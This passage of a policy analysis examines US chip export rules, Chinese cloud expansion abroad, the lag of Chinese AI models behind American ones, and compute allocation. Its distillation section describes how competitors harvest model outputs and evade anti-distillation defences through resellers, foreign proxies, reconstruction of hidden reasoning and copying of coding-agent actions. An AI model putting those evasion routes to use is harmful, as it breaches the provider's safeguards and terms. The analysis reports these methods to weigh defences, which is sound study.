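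Chinese developers that lose access to chips in places such as Johor could also try to rent capacity in the United States, because the rule does not cover American data centres. The Carnegie Endowment notes that BIS has limited tools there, since selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if its parent is foreign. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify the point.

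A court could also weaken the rule. BIS previously advised that export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access. The House passed the bill, but the Senate had not voted on it by mid-November. A data-centre operator could argue that BIS would not have needed the bill if it already had the power.

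Politics may matter more than the factors above. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed Commerce to issue it. But Commerce decides on the licences, and ChinaTalk found no stated criteria for those decisions. President Trump then pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had long argued for selling to China, and it did so on 23 November. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome lies between strict enforcement and a deal with Beijing, because shifting influence in the White House and fear of Chinese retaliation will keep Washington from committing to either.

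## Whether more chips would let China sell cloud services abroad

Chinese companies rent computing power abroad because they have too little of their own, but some opponents of chip sales expect that a large inflow of American chips would turn China into a seller. They argue that China would get more chips than it needs at home, and that its companies would install them in data centres in China or abroad and sell AI services to other countries. Those sales would bring in revenue and make the buyers dependent on China.

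When IFP opposed sales of the B30A in October 2025, it argued that Chinese cloud companies with the chip would take business from American ones, both in China and elsewhere. If chip output was fixed, sales to China would also leave American cloud companies with fewer chips to serve customers abroad. The claim about Chinese customers is plausible, because a company such as ByteDance would have less reason to rent from Oracle if it could buy the chips itself. IFP offers no estimate for customers in third countries. Its B30A scenarios count chips and leave out the market for cloud services.

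Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) gives a different version. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba run data centres in many countries, especially poorer ones, on older chips. China can spare those chips because American chips, whether licensed, smuggled or rented abroad, meet demand in China. This version requires only that American chips replace Chinese ones, not that China has a surplus. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for foreign customers, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

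The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, runs a programme to export American AI systems. One of the programme's stated purposes is to make other countries less dependent on AI from adversaries. That purpose applies regardless of how China obtains its chips.

### Whether China has chips to spare

In September 2026 Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said the company could not meet demand even in China and so had no plan for a full international expansion. He added that Huawei supplies limited volumes to some countries where demand is particularly strong, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Tom's Hardware earlier reported that Huawei's target of about 750,000 Ascend 950PRs for 2026 would probably fall short of demand. The high price of H200 servers on the mainland also suggests that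 few Chinese companies have chips they cannot use.

Large imports would ease the shortage but probably not end it. IFP's smallest export scenario for the H200 adds about 2 million H100e. Without such sales, IFP expects China's supply to grow by 4.2 million H100e in 2027, so the extra chips equal about six months of growth. Chinese companies already plan to use that growth at home.

China could still export despite a shortage at home, since companies often sell abroad early to win customers and a government may value influence more than extra capacity. But Anthropic's scenario depends on Beijing allowing American chips in and Chinese chips out. In 2026 Beijing instead held back most H200s and steered inference towards Chinese chips, which keeps Ascends at home.

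### The Chinese cloud companies' foreign business

Alibaba has the largest announced plans. Alibaba Cloud operates 107 availability zones (separate data centres or groups of them) in 31 regions worldwide, including China (Alibaba Cloud, 2026). By September 2027 it plans to open its first regions in Türkiye, Finland and the Netherlands and to expand in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, France and Hong Kong. The Business Times' *Alibaba to add data centres in Europe, Middle East amid AI push* reports that Alibaba had also recently opened facilities in Brazil and France.

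Alibaba aims to have 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, and in 2025 it announced a $53 billion, three-year investment plan. Citigroup estimates that the 20 gigawatts could bring in more than $160 billion in cloud revenue from customers outside the Alibaba group. Many of those customers are in China, so this is not a forecast of exports.

The other companies' plans are smaller or less definite. According to Global Times' *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (2026), Tencent Cloud signed a memorandum with a Saudi technology firm in September to explore cooperation. ByteDance's cloud arm, BytePlus, announced its first public cloud region in the Middle East and Africa, which will use the existing data centres of the Saudi telecoms company Mobily. Huawei Cloud scheduled an AI cluster rental service to launch overseas on 30 November.

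All of these companies are far behind the market leaders. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than half of the cloud market, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, a Fortune article by Bresnick (2026) with Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen.

A count of regions is also a poor measure of AI capacity, because cloud companies earn much of their money from storage and ordinary computing, which need no AI chips. At the power use of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, Alibaba's planned 20 gigawatts of sites would hold about 9.5 million H100e, more than ten times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. Later chips will do more work per watt, and some of the space will go to ordinary servers, but Alibaba would still need far more AI chips than Chinese factories now supply.

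American rules block most ways of getting Nvidia chips into these foreign sites. Purchases for foreign subsidiaries and large rentals both need licences, and H200s sold to China have to stay there. The rental limit, as The Vanguard USA describes it, depends on who gets access, so it should also apply to a Chinese cloud company that rents chips to serve a Brazilian bank.

Chinese companies could still serve foreigners from data centres in China. Chatbot users would hardly notice the extra signal delay, but data law is a harder problem. Chen Jing, of a Chinese research society, told Global Times that stricter data-sovereignty requirements are partly driving demand for Chinese cloud services abroad, and that local data centres help customers meet them. A company with such customers needs chips in their country. Alibaba may use its own chips. ITPro's *Alibaba Cloud eyes European gains in global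 infrastructure build-out* (2026) reports that Alibaba's next AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, should go on sale in the first quarter of 2027.

### Exports of Ascend systems

Huawei's foreign AI chip business so far consists mostly of talks. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) names Malaysia and Egypt as markets the company is exploring. In June, Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026) reported that Huawei was also considering Latin America. The most specific case is Malaysia, which was weighing Huawei chips for a $494 million "sovereign AI" project, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (2026).

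That project is small enough for Huawei to supply even during a shortage. One analyst puts the price of a CloudMatrix 384 at $8 million. At that price, the whole budget would buy 61 systems with about 23,400 processors, or roughly 19,000 H100e. This is an upper limit because the budget must also pay for buildings and power, yet it is only 2% of Huawei's estimated 2026 output. Ten such projects would take about a fifth of that output. Huawei can therefore supply a few showcase projects abroad, but a business on the scale of the American cloud companies would take chips that its Chinese customers are waiting for.

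Buyers abroad may also want better systems than Huawei's. Tom's Hardware expects the high power consumption of Huawei's large systems to make them much less competitive wherever customers can get Nvidia or AMD chips.

### How many chips one country would need

The number of chips needed to serve a foreign country depends mostly on what its people do with AI. Suppose a country has 50 million people, and half of them use a Chinese AI service every day. Casual users might each need 1,000 tokens a day, the figure in ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese demand. People who regularly work with documents or search the web might need 10,000. China's own use is a guide to heavy use, including agents and business software. Official Chinese statistics put it at several hundred trillion tokens a day. Even 200 trillion would be about 143,000 per person in China, and at that rate a country of 50 million would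 use 7.1 trillion a day.

The table uses two serving rates from earlier sections. In the first section's example, one H200 running a 50-billion-parameter model produces about 85 million tokens a day. ChinaTalk's estimate for business use, 800,000 tokens an hour, comes to 19 million a day. Both columns use ChinaTalk's assumption that chips are busy 55% of the time.

| Use in a country of 50 million | Tokens a day | H200s at the faster rate | H200s at the slower rate |
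|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million casual users | 25 billion | 530 | 2,400 |
| 25 million regular users | 250 billion | 5,300 | 24,000 |
| Everyone at China's reported average | 7.1 trillion | 150,000 | 680,000 |

Ordinary chatbots therefore need few chips. Even at the slower rate, a quarter of the roughly 100,000 H200s that reached China in 2026 could serve all the regular users. China could already provide this service to several countries, so larger imports would make little difference to the service.

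But at China's reported average, one country would need between a sixth and three-quarters of Huawei's yearly output. The 2 million H200s in IFP's smallest export scenario would serve about 13 such countries at the faster rate and 3 at the slower one, if China kept none for itself. These figures probably overstate the need, because China's token count may include a lot of text that takes little computing power to process. Even so, large imports seem likely to matter most for selling agents and business software, which are also the uses that can bring in serious revenue.

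### Chinese models on American chips

China needs chips to sell computing power abroad, but it may be able to spread its models without them. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters. Bresnick and his co-authors point out that American companies such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks already serve Chinese models to users on American chips. At least 16 companies headquartered outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon through its Bedrock service. Nvidia also publishes resources to help customers run Chinese models on its hardware.

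The authors conclude that when the US succeeds in exporting its chips, it undermines its other aim of having the world use American models. China gains influence and its developers gain revenue, while someone else pays for the hardware. The revenue may be modest, because a company hosting an open-weight model can often keep what it charges unless it has an agreement with the developer.

Global Times reported that Chinese models processed nearly 61.2 trillion tokens in one week of September 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many models. That is 8.7 trillion a day, about what 100,000 H200s would produce in the first section's example. OpenRouter can send requests to hosts in China or America, so the figure measures demand for Chinese models but does not show whose chips ran them. Like the Chinese national figure, it also probably includes tokens that take little computing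 to process.

Two developments could make Chinese-owned chips more important. First, Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be increasingly keeping their best models private instead of releasing them openly. A developer that keeps its parameters secret has to run the model itself or find a host it trusts, so its foreign sales depend on the chips it can use. Second, models are getting larger. The Business Times reports that Alibaba is training models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, a single copy would fill the memory of 36 to 71 H200s, with no room for users' caches, which makes a small foreign site less practical. Anthropic also finds that businesses have adopted Chinese open-weight models more slowly than the leading closed ones, so popularity on OpenRouter may not lead to large corporate contracts.

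### Whether refusing to sell helps Huawei abroad

According to Rhodium Group, however, Jensen Huang and other influential figures in technology argue that tighter controls would speed up China's move to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. IFP describes and rejects a related argument for chip sales, that losing orders at home would also weaken Huawei as a competitor in other countries.

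Xu's statement suggests that refusing to sell Nvidia chips to China probably reduces Huawei's exports for the next year or two. Huawei keeps its chips in China because Chinese demand exceeds its output. If Nvidia chips met part of that demand, that would free some Ascends for export, as in Anthropic's scenario.

The supporters' case is stronger over a longer period, but much depends on Chinese chip production. Rhodium Group estimates that with strict controls, the American advantage in 2030 would be 17-fold if production grows slowly, but only fivefold if it grows quickly. In the second case, Huawei might have enough chips to sell widely abroad, and American sales could do little to prevent this if Beijing kept protecting Huawei's home market.

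The warning about Huawei applies better to American restrictions on third countries. Since November 2026, most shipments of advanced American chips to Malaysia and Brazil have needed a licence, and Huawei is looking for customers in Malaysia and Latin America. A government that cannot count on getting Nvidia chips has a reason to accept weaker ones from Huawei. But this cannot fully explain Malaysia's interest, because Malaysia was considering Huawei two months before the rule, while Nvidia chips were still arriving in Johor in large numbers.

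### The American programme to export AI systems

Washington is responding by promoting American systems in markets China might enter. In Executive Order 14320, President Trump told the Commerce Department to help companies export "full-stack" packages. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists five required layers: hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. A package is presumed to meet the American-content test if at least 51% of its hardware value comes from the United States. Chinese companies cannot take part. Applicants must name a target market and the foreign competitors there, and they have a better chance where American involvement could influence a choice between American and Chinese technology.

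Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the programme's rollout in March as delayed and sometimes confused. Companies had until the end of June to apply, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. The Commerce Department selected 33 consortia on 16 November. By then it had replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for "Super Intelligence".

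American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", as Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) calls it. Selected packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. According to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, selection brings government support but not an export contract. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in June that the government might approve only deals that industry would pursue anyway.

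A second route opened on 30 November for companies with a particular deal in mind, which need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. This should make sales easier, but it also weakens the programme's defence against the problem that Bresnick and his co-authors describe. A buyer who takes only the hardware can run DeepSeek on it instead of the American model included in the full package.

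The United States can offer far more hardware than Huawei. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a November agreement to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced chips. At Epoch AI's prices for Blackwell chips, even $20 billion would buy 1.2–1.5 million H100e, more than Huawei's estimated output for all of 2026. Some of that money would go to servers and networks, and the agreement allows exports but doesn't guarantee them.

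### Whether customers would become dependent

Anthropic expects Chinese data centres abroad to give Beijing significant influence over the markets they serve. It likens this to Huawei's earlier strategy of selling cheap, "good enough" equipment, but does not estimate how much influence Beijing would gain. The idea is plausible, because the November rule shows how a government can use its control of computing power against those who rent it.

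The rule is effective because Chinese developers have few substitutes for Nvidia chips. Alibaba's foreign customers, by contrast, can switch to Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and a business that uses DeepSeek can move to another of the model's many hosts. Alibaba sells a product, Smart Fusion, that lets customers use several models through a single interface, according to ITPro. A government that built its own systems on Huawei's Ascend chips would be more dependent, because it would have to adapt its software to leave Huawei. Malaysia's project would therefore be a better test of dependence than the opening of another cloud region.

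Foreign demand for Chinese AI is the best-supported step in the argument, but American chips already meet part of that demand. Evidence from 2026 contradicts the idea that China has chips to spare, and the claim about dependence is still mostly unsupported. A large inflow of chips would help Chinese companies sell agents and closed models abroad if Beijing let the chips in and US rules left the companies a way to use them for foreign customers.

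## Whether a lead in computing power produces a lead in models

Foreign customers can choose Chinese models because those models are nearly as good as American ones, even though China has far fewer chips. In October 2026, IFP estimated that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. Yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

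80,000 Hours applies the 16-fold ratio to the two countries, while ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies it to their top laboratories and says it includes chips rented abroad. The second reading fits better with the national counts, which range from 7-fold by location to 14-fold by ownership. It is also plausible in absolute terms. Five American developers used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a 16-fold ratio would give the top Chinese laboratories about 380,000.

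### Measuring the lag in months

The usual measure of the gap between American and Chinese models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Few models are tested on all the same benchmarks, so Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, which places all the AI models on one scale. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI reports that it has averaged seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

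scaling01 calls this a backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach today's best score, and estimating it requires forecasting chips, talent and much else. Even the backward-looking gap fluctuates, because developers release models only every few weeks or months.

Single comparisons are also imprecise. In December 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, and GPT-5.2 Pro, released ten days later, scored 152.0. If that 7.4-point difference corresponded to the average lag of seven months, the frontier was rising by about a point a month. At that rate, Epoch's interval for the DeepSeek model, 141.0 to 147.2, spans roughly six months of progress.

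Percentages make the gap between models look misleadingly small. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese scores at 6%, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The 7.4 points between DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 in the example above are only 5% of the higher score, so a 6% gap does not mean the models are nearly equal.

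Public tests may also overstate the ability of Chinese models. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* argues that models have already seen so much of the world's digitised text that a high benchmark score is weak evidence of how they would handle new questions. The best check is a test the developer has not seen. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran such tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading models. DeepSeek had described the model as roughly equal to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5, except in mathematics, where it nearly matched the leading models.

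Moonshot called Kimi K3, released in July 2026, comparable to Anthropic's Claude Fable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire wrote that K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model but disputed Moonshot's claim, citing a joint assessment by the American and British governments. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that K3 reached the top of Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, but a high rank in coding does not establish that K3 matches Claude Fable on other tasks.

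However, government tests do not always show a longer lag. NDTV also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, in a study covering only cybersecurity tasks, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a 4.4-month lag based on the length of the tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Both Mozilla and CAISI have an interest in the result, since Mozilla promotes open models and CAISI belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead.

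By late November 2026 the gap looked larger. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Claude Fable 5.2 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 on an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis. In September Mozilla had found the best open model only three points behind the leader. Artificial Analysis made its tests harder in between, which partly explains the increase.

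Tests that flatter Chinese models therefore seem to understate their lag by a month or two. ChinaTalk adds another two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for a while, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. These corrections would bring the lag to roughly 10 or 11 months. For tests to explain the whole puzzle, Chinese models would have to be about 13 months behind on new, private questions, and neither CAISI nor the British institute found that.

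### What a 16-fold advantage should be worth

The 13 months are IFP's estimate of the lead that American laboratories should have from computing power alone, based on how capabilities have scaled with compute in the past. The calculation works like the one for compute delay:

lag in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

With training compute growing fivefold a year, a 16-fold ratio amounts to a 21-month lead. For the lead to be 13 months, growth would have to be about 13-fold a year. The extra growth must come from better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same result with fewer calculations. Researchers multiply the growth in hardware by the gain in efficiency to get the growth in "effective compute", so the efficiency gain would have to be 13 ÷ 5, or 2.6-fold a year.

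Published estimates allow that. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The paper's data end in 2023, before developers began to spend heavily on training models to reason. The fivefold growth rate also describes single training runs, while IFP's ratio covers all of the laboratories' compute. Thirteen months is a reasonable estimate, but the uncertainty in algorithmic progress alone gives a range of 10 to 15 months.

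No plausible rate of progress would cut the expected lag to 6.5 months, because effective compute would have to grow about 170-fold a year and algorithms would have to improve more than 30-fold.

The compute ratio matters just as much. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage over China at nine to one, but a leading American laboratory's advantage over a Chinese one at only about 3.5 to one. The table gives the expected lag for each ratio if hardware grows fivefold a year.

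| American advantage in compute | No algorithmic progress | 1.8-fold a year | 2.6-fold a year | 5.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (IFP, top laboratories) | 21 months | 15 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 9 (Parrack, national) | 16 months | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 3.5 (Parrack, one laboratory against another) | 9 months | 7 months | 6 months | 5 months |

At Parrack's lower ratio, computing power alone predicts a lag of about six months, so there is no puzzle. But few Chinese developers can be that close to OpenAI in computing power. To be within a factor of 3.5 at the end of 2025, a laboratory would have needed about 500,000 H100e, half of everything Chinese companies officially owned. ByteDance, with its large rented clusters, might approach that. The strongest Chinese models in these tests came from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, much smaller companies. AI Futures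 Project's *Why America Wins* estimated in 2025 that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute, compared with 5–10% for OpenAI and about 15% for Google.

Growth rates in training compute make the small Chinese lag even harder to explain. The Independent's *China rapidly closing gap in race to human-level AI, report says* reported in April 2025 that, according to Stanford University's AI Index, training compute for the top ten Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold elsewhere. If effective compute at the frontier grows 13-fold a year, that difference should add more than two months to the lag every year. CAISI finds that the gap is widening, but The Decoder notes that the gap had stayed roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index.

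### What distillation can explain

IFP attributes half of the expected lead, 6.5 months, to distillation. To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions and uses its answers and, if possible, its reasoning as training data. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) traces the method to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. Developers everywhere use it on their own models, and the dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission.

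Distillation has become more valuable because American developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of the computing goes into attempts that fail. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms now devote more than half their computing resources to techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A company that distils the finished model gets the successful methods without repeating the failed attempts. CNAS (2026) adds that the developer can use the compute it saves for reinforcement learning of its own, so the gains from the two techniques compound.

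Anthropic has published the largest counts. In February 2026 it reported more than 16 million exchanges between its models and three Chinese developers. About 13 million of these were by MiniMax, which concentrated on coding agents. In September it reported more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months, including 151 million from Alibaba. Anthropic competes with these companies, and message counts do not measure what the companies learned.

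Generating the text takes too little computing power to explain the saving, so distillation can save months only if the answers pass on the results of training that took much more. If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, producing them all would take about 940,000 H100e-hours at ChinaTalk's serving rate for business use. That is a third of the training time DeepSeek reported for V3, and about 0.3% of what training Grok 4 would take at 40% utilisation.

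Some experiments show that distillation, which trains one model on another's output, can improve a weaker model. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, the Hindustan Times reports. IFP used DeepSeek's distillation experiments to calibrate its estimate. But in those experiments the teacher was DeepSeek's own model, the student was small, and the answers were easy to check. The gap between teacher and student is much narrower for a laboratory trying to build one of the world's best models, so distillation may help it less.

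80,000 Hours likens the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is the same estimate in other units. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, four times the compute is worth half that, because two fourfold increases multiply to 16. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington also thinks the lag could almost double without distillation, but from a lag of three to six months.

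ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", borrowed from cycling, because Chinese developers gain from following in other ways too. They can buy training tasks and datasets months later at a fraction of the price, learn which ideas worked, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk therefore suspects the total benefit is somewhat more than 6.5 months. Its figures are not fully consistent. The measured lag of seven months, two more for unreleased models and at least 6.5 for drafting add up to more than 15 months, but ChinaTalk estimates in its summary that China would be 13–14 months behind without American help.

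Several people who follow model training closely think such estimates are too high. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new model an efficient start in reasoning, but argues that they are not the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the benefit varies widely. It can be large when a laboratory has no system for training a particular skill, but most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data. Chan told the House Select Committee on China that distillation does not fully explain China's progress.

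Other evidence shows that distillation is common but doesn't measure its effect. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It found that distillation had moved from research into industry, often to build small models that are cheap to run. Chinese models also sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, which shows that their training data included outputs from American models, though some of this text could have come from the open web.

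Stronger defences against distillation are now providing a better test. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that harvested data has fallen by 90–99% since it strengthened its defences. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November 2026, explains why protecting a model's exact reasoning matters. In OpenAI's tests, according to ChinaTalk, attackers' success in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%. If IFP is right and the defences hold, Chinese models developed after these changes should fall towards 13 months behind, whereas the lag should grow much less if the critics are right.

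The test has weaknesses because resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding agents are especially hard to protect because developers can see which files they edit and which tests they run. A Chinese laboratory can copy those actions, check the resulting code automatically, and continue with its own reinforcement learning.

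ByteDance offers a second test of how much distillation helps. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with Washington, while the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that he thought ByteDance could never overtake Claude by copying it. If distillation is worth months of progress, ByteDance should lose ground to Chinese competitors that still distill, after allowing for its larger supply of chips.

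### Published methods and the DeepSeek case

Ideas spread between laboratories even when nobody copies a model's outputs. Once a competitor knows that something is possible, it knows where to spend its effort. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

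Epoch still thinks that such spillovers probably cannot close the gap. Spillovers narrow it only if they help poorer laboratories more than richer ones. The lag formula assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms at any given date, so the 13-month estimate already accounts for published methods. Only an additional Chinese advantage in efficiency could shorten the lag.

DeepSeek is the usual example of such an advantage. It released V3 in December 2024 and said that training had cost less than $6 million. A month later, after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. The training figure covers only V3's final run, which took 2.788 million H800-hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. It leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips.

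DeepSeek's training run for V3 was efficient, but not far outside the trend. Assuming 40% utilisation, V3's chip-hours equal about 4×10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. Algorithmic progress of 2.6-fold a year would cut the computation needed for the same performance about 5.3-fold in that time. V3 was also better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat the trend, but American laboratories had improved their methods by then too.

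DeepSeek's best-known design change, multi-head latent attention, shrinks the cache a model keeps for each user. DeepSeek published the technique, so American developers can use it too. ChinaTalk argues that American innovations of this kind far outnumber Chinese ones, and Anson Ho of Epoch sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find improvements faster, since they can run fewer experiments. DeepSeek V4 fits this view, as its efficiency showed mainly in its price. In CAISI's tests, it trailed the American frontier by eight months but cost less than GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven.

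An outside team could test whether DeepSeek's performance comes from its design or from distillation by training a model with the same published design on data that contains no outputs from American models. If that model performed as well as DeepSeek's, the design would explain the performance. Researchers could also compare Chinese laboratories with others that have similar budgets and read the same papers but do not distil competitors' models.

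### Rented and smuggled chips

Anthropic attributes the small gap to distillation and to loopholes in export controls. Chinese developers have gone to some trouble to use those loopholes. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers, with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data.

IFP's 16-fold ratio already includes the rented chips. IFP estimates that rented and smuggled chips make up about 46% of China's supply in 2026. If the leading laboratories depend on them to the same degree, losing them all would raise the ratio from 16 to about 30 and lengthen the expected lag by roughly three months. Uncounted chips could explain the observed lag of 6.5 months only if Chinese laboratories had four times as much compute as IFP estimates. If the same were true of the whole country, China would have 18 million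 H100e, nearly as much as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

The rental rule of November 2026 should help to measure the effect of chips, although it came within weeks of the new defences against distillation. Comparing companies can still separate the two effects. A shortage of rented chips should hurt Moonshot and Alibaba more than DeepSeek, which has worked with Huawei, while losing access to the outputs of American models should hurt whichever laboratories relied on them most.

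### How developers divide their compute

Another part of the answer may be that a flagship model uses only a small part of a laboratory's compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, Z.ai (Zhipu) and MiniMax. The rest goes to experiments, trial runs and models that are never released. Training Grok 4 would occupy about 40,000 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation, but its developer was using the equivalent of about 620,000 H100s by the end of 2025.

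OpenAI spends about ten times as much on compute as the two Chinese companies. Epoch explains that a company at the frontier has to test many plausible ideas at large scale to find out which work. A follower can skip much of that testing and put a larger share of its compute into the final model. If an American laboratory uses 10% of its compute for final training and a Chinese one uses 30%, a 16-fold advantage in total compute shrinks to 5.3-fold for the flagship model, and the expected lag falls from 13 months to about eight.

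Those percentages are only illustrative, but they show that following could close most of the gap even without distillation. Epoch also cautions that equal spending on experiments and on a large training run does not buy equal amounts of computation, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Detailed accounts of compute use from more Chinese developers would show how far they shift it towards final runs. If following explains the small lag, the lag should persist after American companies block distillation, as long as Chinese developers can still learn what works.

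Comparing flagship models also doesn't show how well a country can run them for users, which is much of what chips are for. Moonshot's Kimi K2 topped rankings of open models when it was released in July 2025, but it ran so slowly that the company acknowledged users' complaints, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid the same problem. A country can train a good model with a small part of its chips, but serving more users takes more chips. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice that number every week.

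Chips also limit how many experiments a laboratory can run at once. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, assuming that research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute. On the same assumption, a 16-fold advantage would make it four times as fast. American laboratories have not extended their lead at that rate, perhaps because Chinese laboratories get access to so many American results.

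Compute could matter more as AI systems take over research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In October the company's median researcher used $2,400 of agent services a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months. This makes research and inference harder to separate, because serving a model to the laboratory's own staff is now part of developing the next one.

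Agents do not yet replace researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early results on a test of innovation that AI cannot yet do so. OpenAI also says that people remain central to its research, and the success rates it reports are its own measurements.

If agents do become good researchers, the number of copies a country can run will matter as well as the quality of its best model. If the two countries' models were equally capable, Parrack's nine-to-one advantage would let the United States run nine times as many copies. He also calculates that if China put half its compute into research and American laboratories matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for deployment. This is correct if the American laboratories together use as much compute for research as China does. If five of them each used that much, the United States would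 have 13 times as much left.

China can also use some of this capacity. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists the help that Chinese researchers get from using American models as a source of Chinese capability, separate from distillation. A Chinese engineer who writes code with Claude is using American chips for Chinese research, and no estimate of China's compute includes those chips.

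## Whether computing power is the main American advantage

By IFP's estimate, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, yet their models are only about seven months ahead. Many American analysts still consider computing power the country's main advantage. They argue that China roughly matches America in talent and methods but has far fewer chips. Chips determine both how good a country's AI is and how much of it the country can use, and the United States can withhold them from China.

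### Four versions of the argument

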